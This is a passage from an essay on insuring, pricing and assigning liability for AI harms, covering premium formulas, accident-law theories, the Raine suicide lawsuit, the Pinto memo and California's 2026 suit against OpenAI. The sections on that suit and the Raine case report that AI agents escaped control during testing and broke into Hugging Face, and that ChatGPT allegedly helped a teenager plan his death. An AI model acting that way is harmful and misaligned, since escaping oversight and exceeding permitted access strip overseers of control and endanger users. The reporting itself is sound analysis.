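expected payout = chance of a claim × provable share × insurer's share × insured loss

In an example with invented figures, an agent edits a customer's database, and there is a 1% chance of a $110,000 claim. A $10,000 deductible reduces the insured loss to $100,000. The insurer pays 90% of that, and the formula counts only 80% of the result because logs can't always prove that the agent was responsible. The expected payout is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $720.

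The premium then adds a margin for costs and a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected payout + *λ* × average payout in the worst 5% of cases

With a margin *θ* of 20%, the first part of the premium is $864. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% in which the insurer pays $72,000 and another 4% in which it pays nothing, so the average payout across them is $14,400. If the insurer charges 30% of that average (*λ* = 0.3, one of the values Xu and colleagues test), this tail charge adds $4,320, which is five-sixths of the total premium of $5,184.

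Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for everyone who used the same AI product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the details of each job differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for those who remained.

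They also used records of 1,000 real runs by coding agents and assigned each run to one of four types of customer. To test whether the method would work for an unfamiliar type, they set the prices using three types and checked them on the fourth.

| Customer type left out | Jobs | Average error, one price per product | Average error, price per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
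| Read-only access | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Customer support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

These results are weaker than they look because no insurer has released claims data for AI agents. Xu and colleagues instead calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, using much the same information as the prices, so a low error mainly shows that the formula can reproduce those rules. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 sample labels, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. A more informative test compared the risk score with what happened in 5,000 real coding runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score would rate the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer could use the score as one input to a price, but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

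The simulations are more convincing about the trade-off between safety for the insurer and cost for the customer. Raising *λ* from 0.3 to 1 increased how often premiums covered claims and running costs from 24% to 80% of the time, but fewer customers would pay the higher premiums. In the database example, the premium would rise from $5,184 to $15,264.

The method also works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, such as reviewing documents for compliance. Xu and colleagues don't think an insurer can price an agent that sets its own goals, because there are no comparable past jobs. Trout and colleagues would rely more on testing. An insurer would start with an agent's scores on realistic tasks, adjust for its safeguards and industry, and add a charge for failures that affect many customers at once. They argue that claims records will always lag behind what agents can do,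 since the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. Test scores are more current, but an insurer still has to guess how much money a given failure rate will lose.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover themselves

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. That would pay for at most a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. CSIS quotes an Aon executive as saying that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity, meaning money insurers are willing to put at risk, to cover the leading model developers. Airlines and oil companies, by contrast, can buy billions of dollars of cover.

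Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. In one respect this is the most exact pricing in the market, because the company pays the negotiated cost of the harm. But it pays years after the decisions that led to the settlement, whereas an insurer would have asked questions beforehand and might have charged more for a risky practice.

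Both companies have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the firms they insure. A developer's captive charges it an annual premium and pays its claims, so money is set aside before a judgment arrives, and someone has to estimate the expected losses to set the premium. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the loss stays within the same group of companies, and the people who assess the risk answer to the company that creates it. A reinsurer would have its own reasons to inspect the developer's safety work.

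The developers also limit what they owe to business customers by contract, which leaves more of the risk with firms like the gym.

### What firms learn from this market

Insurers have specifically priced only a small part of AI risk. If the AIUC-led estimate is roughly right, that part includes less than a tenth of the agent risk they carry. The share of all AI harm they have specifically priced must be lower still, because insurers' potential losses exclude what developers pay themselves and what victims never claim. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks at all. There have been so few claims that these insurers may not be undercharging by much yet, but they have no good way to find out.

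Suppose the gym is deciding whether to spend $20,000 on testing its chatbot. Under silent cover, testing won't change its premium, and the insurer will pay for most injuries either way. With an exclusion, the gym would pay for injuries itself, so it has a reason to test. But the exclusion applies whether or not the gym tests, so it doesn't help the gym work out which precautions are worth buying. Only a policy whose terms depend on an audit or a measured error rate rewards testing directly, and few businesses have one.

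An exclusion can encourage care only in a firm that knows about it. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that brokers were urging clients to check whether they still had cover for AI. According to Lucas, most clients had not checked by November. A gym that has lost its cover without noticing will take no more care than before, and may be unable to pay a member it injures.

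## What happens to accountability when a victim becomes a data point?

A gym without insurance may be unable to compensate a member its chatbot has injured, but she might want more than money. For *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (1994), Vincent, Young and Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives in England who were taking legal action over medical injuries. Besides compensation, the respondents wanted to know what had happened, to hold the staff or the hospital accountable, and to stop it from happening to someone else.

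Only the wish to protect other patients concerns the rate of harm. The other wishes concern accountability, which consists of explaining what happened, admitting fault, compensating the victim and accepting a sanction.

### What a rate can deliver

A rate can help explain a pattern. For example, ChatGPT Health's poor results on the less obvious emergencies are a clue to why a chatbot might tell a sick man to rest at home. Explaining what happened to Scott Winters also requires asking what OpenAI knew about such failures when it released the model. Even if its engineers can't say why the model produced a particular sentence, they can say what they tested and what they decided, and OpenAI has to account for that conduct.

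A developer that reports failures in 9% of its test conversations admits that its product is imperfect, but not that it wronged anybody. Injured people seem to care about the difference. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to settle. 73% were inclined to take the offer when the cyclist apologised and accepted responsibility, compared with 52% when there was no apology and 35% when the cyclist expressed sympathy without accepting responsibility. The experiment was small and the injuries were imaginary, but it suggests that a company is unlikely to win people over by calling a death a tragedy while denying that it caused it.

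Rates are most useful for compensation. A company that can predict how many people its service will injure can set money aside without waiting for a lawsuit, and a no-fault scheme could pay the victims, though someone would still have to identify them.

A regulator could also use a rate to impose sanctions, for example by fining a developer for every injury above a limit. The fine would then depend on the amount of harm and not on how the developer behaved. A company that found a dangerous fault and hid it would pay the same fine as one that missed the fault despite careful testing, if their injury rates were equal. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because its staff left out information about one collision, and no crash rate would have revealed that omission.

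### Two theories of accident law

How much these gaps matter depends on what accident law is for. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that its main purpose is to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. He counted as costs the injuries themselves, the extra hardship when one person bears a large loss alone, and the expense of running the legal system.

Suppose a chatbot developer can add an automatic check that costs $3 million a year and prevents 20 injuries a year, each costing $200,000. The check prevents $4 million in losses, so the developer should add it. The developer could also hire nurses to review risky conversations for $10 million a year, which would prevent ten more injuries and $2 million in losses. Under Calabresi's theory, the developer is right not to hire them, even though ten people a year then suffer injuries it could have prevented.

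On this theory, the purpose of paying the ten victims is to give the developer a reason to look for cheaper precautions and to spread the loss among all the customers. If payment serves those purposes badly, the case for it weakens. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld makes this argument about holding AI companies liable without proof of fault. Many victims already have health insurance, so the company's liability insurer would often cover an injury that another policy already covers. Customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Unless the rule improves safety enough to justify that expense, it could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

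Corrective justice theorists think this gets the relationship between the parties wrong. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Ernest Weinrib argues that a wrong connects the person who did it with the person who suffered it. If the purpose of liability were deterrence, the state could fine the wrongdoer and keep the money. If it were compensation, a public fund could pay everyone with the same injury, including people hurt by lightning. Neither purpose explains why a court makes the wrongdoer pay the victim.

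In *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a related theory, civil recourse. They argue that the law gives a victim the power to demand a response from whoever wronged her, and lets her decide whether to use it. A falling injury rate doesn't satisfy her demand, just as a borrower who starts repaying everyone else on time still owes the lender he missed.

Calabresi's side can best reply by asking which rule people would choose before anyone knows who will get hurt. Most would presumably want the one that makes injury least likely, and money spent on lawyers can't also go on prevention. In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), Carroll and colleagues at RAND estimated that claimants received about 42 cents of every dollar that defendants and insurers had spent on the litigation. Paying the victim is also practical, because it rewards the person with the best evidence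 for bringing it to court. Calabresi himself accepted that a system of accident law must be just, however cheap it is.

Defenders of Goldberg and Zipursky's theory can answer that a cheaper system benefits different people from those it injures. A bereaved parent did not agree to that trade and gains nothing from it. The theory also lets governments reduce the incident rate through regulation, so reducing harm conflicts with preserving victims' claims only when someone proposes to remove those claims in exchange for less total harm.

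Jeremy Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) raised a harder problem for corrective justice. Two equally careless drivers look away from the road for the same moment. One hits a motorcyclist and owes millions, while the other drives on and owes nothing. This is a serious objection to making an ordinary driver's liability depend on luck. The objection is weaker for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because at that scale a careless decision is almost certain to injure somebody, and luck determines which users are injured but has little effect on how many.

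The theories disagree most about the ten people whom the nurses would have saved. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, and by that test the developer was careful and owes them nothing. Weinrib rejects that test in favor of an English approach, under which someone who creates a substantial risk to others can't excuse it by saying it was expensive to avoid. A developer that knows its failure rate and keeps selling the product would find this standard much harder to meet.

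### The Raine family and the 0.15%

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Two months later, while the suit was pending, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

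The 0.15% figure counts people who may be in danger. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To calculate an incident rate, one would need to know how often ChatGPT answered such people badly and how often a bad answer led to harm. OpenAI reported a 65% fall in bad replies but did not give the starting rate in ordinary conversations. If 10% of the 1.2 million had been getting a bad reply, the number would have dropped from 120,000 to 42,000 a week, compared with a drop from 12,000 to 4,200 if the starting rate was 1%.

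Even the 0.15% is uncertain, because signs of danger are rare and detectors make mistakes. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A detector that recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would produce 1,350 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so over 40% of its flags would be wrong. These accuracy figures are invented, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a bad reply, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

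The Raines' lawsuit concerns one set of conversations, in which they allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI weakened safeguards before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, and that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing. If the flagging allegation is true, Adam was a data point in OpenAI's systems while he was still alive, and somebody could have acted on the flags.

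OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In its court filing, the company said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. It accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

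Citing the more than 100 helpline referrals means judging the chatbot's treatment of one boy by its rate of good replies. The referrals are relevant, since a chatbot that kept making them is different from one that never did. But a hundred good replies can't show that a later bad one was harmless, any more than a doctor's hundred correct prescriptions excuse a fatal one. A court has to look at the replies the family complains about and decide whether they contributed to his death.

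Besides citing percentages, OpenAI has acknowledged that mental health-related lawsuits "involve real people." It did so in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it answered the Raines' suit, where it also promised to handle such cases with care and transparency. So far it has offered the Raines sympathy and a contested explanation, but has not admitted fault.

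The case is still unresolved. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raines' suit is among them (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More suits were expected to join in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

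Coordinating the cases saves each family from proving the same facts about GPT-4o separately, but it can also turn the victims back into data points. In 2007, the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, without admitting fault, to settle tens of thousands of claims over its painkiller Vioxx. Administrators scored each claimant by factors such as age, injury and how long they had taken the drug. There are far fewer ChatGPT cases, but a large settlement could similarly pay the Raines without giving them a public finding about Adam.

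### Do people care less about a statistic?

Psychologists have long suspected that people care less about victims when they are presented as statistics. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money to save one sick girl but hardly react to a tax cut that will let a hospital decline and cause a few more deaths. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested the idea in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people $5 for an unrelated task and invited them to give some of it to charity. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger, and $1.43 after reading both. The statistics seemed to weaken the effect of her story.

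Later research makes the effect look much smaller. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the 2007 research, asking 1,004 people about hypothetical donations, and found no effect. A hypothetical donation may not arouse the same feelings as giving up real money, but it would be rash to assume that publishing a percentage makes the public indifferent.

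Anonymity may protect the wrongdoer as well. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) found that people punished an uncooperative player in a game more severely once that player had been selected, even though they learned nothing else about the player. A failure rate leaves out both the victim and the engineer or executive whose decision contributed to the harm. A lawsuit names both, which may be one reason companies prefer to discuss the rate.

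When a child has died, officials reject judging harm by its rate. "One child harmed is one too many," California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said of Adam Raine in September 2025, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. This would rule out cars and most medicines if it were a limit on how often a product may fail, but it can also mean that every injured child has a claim, whatever the average rate of harm, which is close to Goldberg and Zipursky's view.

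### The Pinto memo and the cost of measuring

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury ordered Ford to pay Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

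The case became famous for a Ford memo that put a price on burning to death. It considered a change to fuel systems that would cost $11 a vehicle and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 | $49.5 million |
| Cost | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, refutes the popular story that Ford used this sum to decide that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn. Ford wrote the memo for the federal road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The memo covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in cars and light trucks from all American manufacturers. The $200,000 value of a life came from the regulator, and the jury never saw the memo.

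This does not fully clear Ford. Other evidence at the trial indicated that Ford knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off inexpensive improvements, and the appeal court upheld the punishment, reasoning that Ford had balanced lives against profits. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although it did worse in rear-end crashes with fire. Someone comparing only total deaths per car would have seen nothing unusual about the Pinto.

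For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service short accounts of companies that had sold a product with a known danger. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of making the product safer with the value of the lives this would save. Respondents tended to punish those companies more than companies that had made no such comparison. Their awards went up when the company placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful. The larger number seems to have given respondents a higher starting point for their awards.

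Viscusi's respondents read a short summary and decided alone, while real juries hear both sides and discuss the case. Exxon also helped fund the wider programme of jury research that included this work, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of that funding. But real cases point the same way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion over a car fire, which the judge later reduced. The jurors had seen an engineer's 1973 note that put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at about $2.40 per car.

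A company that learns from these cases might stop estimating risks, or at least stop writing the estimates down. This would be bad on either theory, because the company would miss precautions worth buying and victims would lose evidence. The number of companies that have reacted this way is unknown. Avoiding estimates also carries legal risk, because a court can hold a manufacturer liable for a hazard it should have discovered. And Viscusi's respondents were reacting to a company that put a price on lives and then left the danger in place, not just to one that measured a risk.

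OpenAI published figures on suicidal users while the Raines were suing it, so the threat of a jury has not stopped it from measuring. Those figures include no dollar amounts, though, and the threat may still influence what the company writes down. An internal analysis weighing extra safeguards against the users OpenAI would lose by adding them would help executives make a sensible decision, but plaintiffs could also use it against the company, much as critics used the Pinto memo against Ford.

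### Who pays when the contract has a cap?

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually accepts a limit on how much it can recover if the model fails. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have generally set the limit at the fees the business paid over the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as some copyright claims. CSIS argues that some of the risk these limits leave with businesses then passes to consumers.

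For a gym that pays $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400. Suppose the gym has $80,000 and its insurance excludes AI. Its chatbot's advice then causes a member $300,000 of harm, and a court holds the gym liable.

| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI developer, under the contract | $2,400 |
| Gym | $80,000 |
| Injured member and her health insurer | $217,600 |

The developer pays less than 1% of the loss, even if the fault was in its model. That gives it little reason to investigate, so the member may not get an explanation.

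The member can still try to sue the developer directly. She did not sign its contract with the gym, so the cap normally wouldn't bind her. But she would have to prove that the model was defective or the developer was careless, and the developer would probably blame the gym's instructions. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly, however, has accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI cited limited liability in its defence against the Raines, according to an Asianet Newsable headline. Courts are often reluctant to enforce such limits for physical injuries.

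There is a reasonable case for some kind of cap. A developer that charges $200 a month can't supervise how every gym uses its model, and without a limit it would have to charge much more. On Calabresi's theory, the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That might be the gym if it told the chatbot to act as a physiotherapist, but is more likely the developer if the model gives the same bad advice everywhere. A cap based on fees doesn't reflect this distinction, because it makes the developer's share depend on what the gym paid, which has no connection with how badly the member was hurt or who was at fault.

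### California sues OpenAI

A public authority can pursue a wrong even when no victim sues. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. His office had already served the company with a subpoena, a legal order for information, at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

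The state is suing under two laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Attorney General Bonta therefore doesn't have to show that the attack injured a particular Californian. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" and that he had sued "to hold it accountable".

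Bonta also uses a count of incidents to support the accusation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly. The count suggests that OpenAI had warnings, though it can't be turned into a rate without the number of tests. The gap between the two numbers supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

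OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports his statement that, since July, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

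Defending OpenAI on the grounds that everyone has the problem means comparing it with the industry average. American courts have been wary of that comparison since at least 1932, when Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm that the crews would have known about if they had had radios. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, and California is suing under different laws. If other labs lose control of agents as often despite serious precautions, OpenAI could still argue that the break-in was hard to prevent. That argument would not help it answer the charge that it hid most of the incidents.

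Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI adopt safer practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the defendants would together owe $265,000. If it counted a misleading safety promise once for each of a million people who read it, they would owe $5 billion.

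## Does pricing and insuring harm weaken deterrence?

A penalty of $265,000 would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions, while one of $5 billion would give it a strong reason to control its agents. Deterrence depends on the size of the bill, who pays it and when. A company with liability insurance pays a premium every year and its insurer pays most of the damages, so the company may have less reason to prevent accidents. Economists have worked out when insurance should have this effect, and researchers have looked for it in factories, on roads, on corporate boards and in police departments.

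### How much care a company buys

In the standard model, a company that has to pay for the harm it causes makes Calabresi's comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents. It adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the liability it saves.

Suppose a chatbot company risks causing a $1 million injury and can buy safety testing in blocks of $20,000 a year:

| Spending on testing | Chance of the injury each year | Expected liability | Total cost |
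|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| $40,000 | 3.5% | $35,000 | $75,000 |
| $60,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $85,000 |

The company does best by spending $40,000 on care, because a third $20,000 would save only $10,000. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of harm and *h* the damage, the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. As long as *h* includes everything the victims lose, the same spending also minimises the total cost to society.

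This result depends on victims claiming compensation. If only a quarter of them did, the first block of testing would save the company $10,000 instead of $40,000, so the company would buy no testing. When a chatbot's victims often don't know what harmed them, deterrence may be weak even without insurance.

### What insurance changes

If the company buys full cover at a fixed premium, testing still costs $20,000 a block but no longer saves the company anything, so it stops testing. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. If the insurer expects this, it will charge at least $100,000, which is $25,000 more than the company would have spent on testing and damages combined. The company would therefore gain if it could prove to the insurer that it was being careful.

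*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) considers both an insurer that knows how its customers behave and one that doesn't. An insurer that can see how much testing the company has done can charge $100,000, $60,000, $35,000 or $25,000 accordingly. These premiums match the figures in the liability column, so the company again spends $40,000, and it is also fully insured.

An insurer that can't see how much testing a customer does can leave part of the loss with the customer. With a deductible of $600,000, the company buys the first block of testing, which saves it $24,000 in expected costs, but not the second, which saves only $15,000. The second block would be worthwhile only if the deductible exceeded $800,000, which would leave the company with less than $200,000 of cover for a $1 million loss. Deductibles restore the incentive to take care by reducing cover, so their use is limited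 by how much uninsured loss a customer can bear.

Experience rating, which sets a customer's premium by its own record of losses, works like a deductible paid in instalments. It suits harms that happen often. In the example, a company that never tests still has a 35% chance of going ten years without an injury, compared with 70% for one that spends $40,000 a year on testing. An insurer would struggle to tell the two apart if both had gone ten years without an injury.

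The insurer can also refuse to cover anyone who doesn't test their model, which seems to have worked better than discounts in cyber insurance. But it has to be able to check, because applicants will say on a form that they test whether or not they do.

Shavell concluded that insurance is desirable even though it can make people and firms less careful, because it spares them from carrying large risks alone. This moral hazard is therefore not a reason to ban insurance, but the argument is weaker when the company could never have paid for the harm.

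### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. It could remove the risk with a precaution that costs $5 million a year.

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

expected liability = 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The precaution's benefit to society is twice its cost, but its benefit to the firm is only a fifth of its cost, so the firm declines it. The firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so it ignores the other $9 billion of the $10 billion harm. It would buy the precaution only if it had more than $5 billion to lose.

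Voluntary insurance won't solve this, because a fair premium for the whole $10 billion would be $10 million a year and the firm's expected liability is only $1 million. If the law required full cover, the result would depend on whether the insurer could verify the precaution. An insurer that could would drop the $10 million charge if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would spend $5 million to save $10 million. If the insurer couldn't verify it, the firm would pay $10 million either way and lose even its weak incentive to take the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds the same general pattern: compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they can't. Requiring firms to hold more assets is an alternative, but it may shut out small firms whose activities are worth having.

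When a firm goes bankrupt, real owners lose expected future profits as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes research by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on firms that want to survive. If the owners in the example expected future profits worth another $5 billion, bankruptcy would cost them $6 billion in all, and the precaution would be worth buying. But a start-up that is more likely to run out of money than to cause a disaster will see a $5 million precaution as a threat to its survival, and may take even less care than the simple calculation predicts.

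There is good evidence that judgment-proof firms behave as the model predicts. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling, which also found that compulsory insurance reduced the damage.

### Factories and roads

The most encouraging evidence on insurance comes from American workplaces. Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. More generous benefits raise employers' premiums. Moore and Viscusi concluded that the safety incentive from those premiums outweighed any moral hazard, and estimated that deaths would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation.

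No state had abolished workers' compensation, so the 20% figure is extrapolated from differences in how generous the benefits were. Evidence from the 1960s loosely supports it. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, inflation eroded the real value of benefits in that decade while accidents rose, and many people concluded that the system was failing. But many other things changed in the 1960s that could also explain the rise in accidents.

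Evidence from road deaths suggests that insurance can weaken deterrence. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They couldn't just compare places with more and fewer insured drivers, because people might be more likely to buy insurance where roads are dangerous. Instead, they relied on compulsory insurance laws, which led some drivers to buy insurance regardless of how dangerous their roads were.

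These laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each percentage-point drop raised road deaths by about 2%. They attribute the increase to newly insured drivers taking less care.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. Suppose 1% of drivers bought insurance and total deaths rose by 2%. If those drivers had been as dangerous as average, their share of deaths would have risen from 1% to about 3%. Even if they had been twice as dangerous as average, they would have had to double the deaths they caused. Many of them had presumably been uninsured because they had few assets to protect, so the threat of a lawsuit should not have been restraining them much.

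The estimates are also hard to reconcile. If compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, and each point raised deaths by 2%, the laws should have raised deaths by almost 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change, and whether the estimate was positive or negative depended on which years and controls they included. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law.

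Cohen and Dehejia's other main result is an estimate that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%, or roughly 2,400 to 3,200 a year nationwide. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and drivers have less scope to sue each other. In 1982 Elisabeth Landes had also found an increase, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran the analysis on more years and found the reverse, and others found no effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that earlier researchers had confused the effects of no-fault with those of compulsory insurance, since most states introduced the two together. Separating them improves the method. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the few years around each law, which reduces the risk of picking up unrelated trends, neither the insurance effect nor the no-fault effect was statistically significant.

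### Boardrooms and police stations

When shareholders sue a company's directors and senior managers, directors' and officers' insurance usually pays, so the insurer has an interest in preventing misconduct. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the industry and found that insurers neither monitored how their customers were run nor controlled the cost of defending lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2007) contrasted this with property and workers' compensation insurers, which make cover conditional on preventing losses.

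Baker and Griffith attribute this partly to managers choosing the policy. Managers buy the insurance with shareholders' money and have little wish to pay extra for an insurer that will monitor them. Insurance that doesn't control moral hazard then weakens the lawsuits that are supposed to discipline managers.

These insurers might still deter misconduct by charging badly run companies more. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) reported that underwriters consider how a company is run, and pay more attention to its "culture" and "character" than to its formal rules. However, *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on Baker and Griffith's later book, says they found that premiums do not vary with risk. Underwriters may well ask about character, but competition then removes the resulting difference in premiums, as happened to many cyber insurers. Either way, the premium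 gives managers no reason to change their behaviour if they can't tell which changes would lower it.

Police insurers are far more active. John Rappaport interviewed more than thirty insurance representatives, lawyers, police chiefs and others for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, according to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site. His 2016 summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog describes insurers that write departments' policies, subsidise simulators for practising decisions about force, and send staff on patrols. One insurer sent people to bars where officers drink, to listen to gossip. Some departments have dismissed officers, and even chiefs, at an insurer's demand. A few towns closed their police forces after losing cover.

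Rappaport also found limits to how well insurers can reduce police misconduct. A small town pays too little in premiums to justify an insurer's individual attention, and has too few claims for experience rating. Wrongful convictions are rare, expensive, and often discovered many years after the misconduct. Insurers seem either to ignore that risk or to overreact to the last big loss. They could help prevent false confessions by charging more to departments that don't film interrogations, but Rappaport knew of none that did.

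Nobody has shown whether this activity outweighs the moral hazard. Some of it may only reduce liability, since a police department can learn to avoid lawsuits without treating people better. O'Rourke, Binder and Su, in *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*, add that insurers need predictable losses more than low ones. In 2020 campaigners in Culver City, California, wanted to halve the police budget and send unarmed staff to some emergencies. The city's insurance broker warned that the city might not be able to get cover, and the budget rose by 6% the following year, though the broker was surely not the only obstacle. An AI insurer could similarly prefer a developer with a familiar, mediocre model to one trying an untested design that might be much safer.

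### Why the results differ

| Cover | What the insurer can see | Who pays the premium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Machines, working practices and frequent injuries | Employer | Fewer deaths |
| Car liability | Claims, but little of the driving | Driver | Probably more deaths |
| Directors' liability | Accounts and interviews, but little of what managers do later | Shareholders | No monitoring |
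| Police liability | Policies, training and claims | Taxpayers | Active monitoring, net effect unknown |

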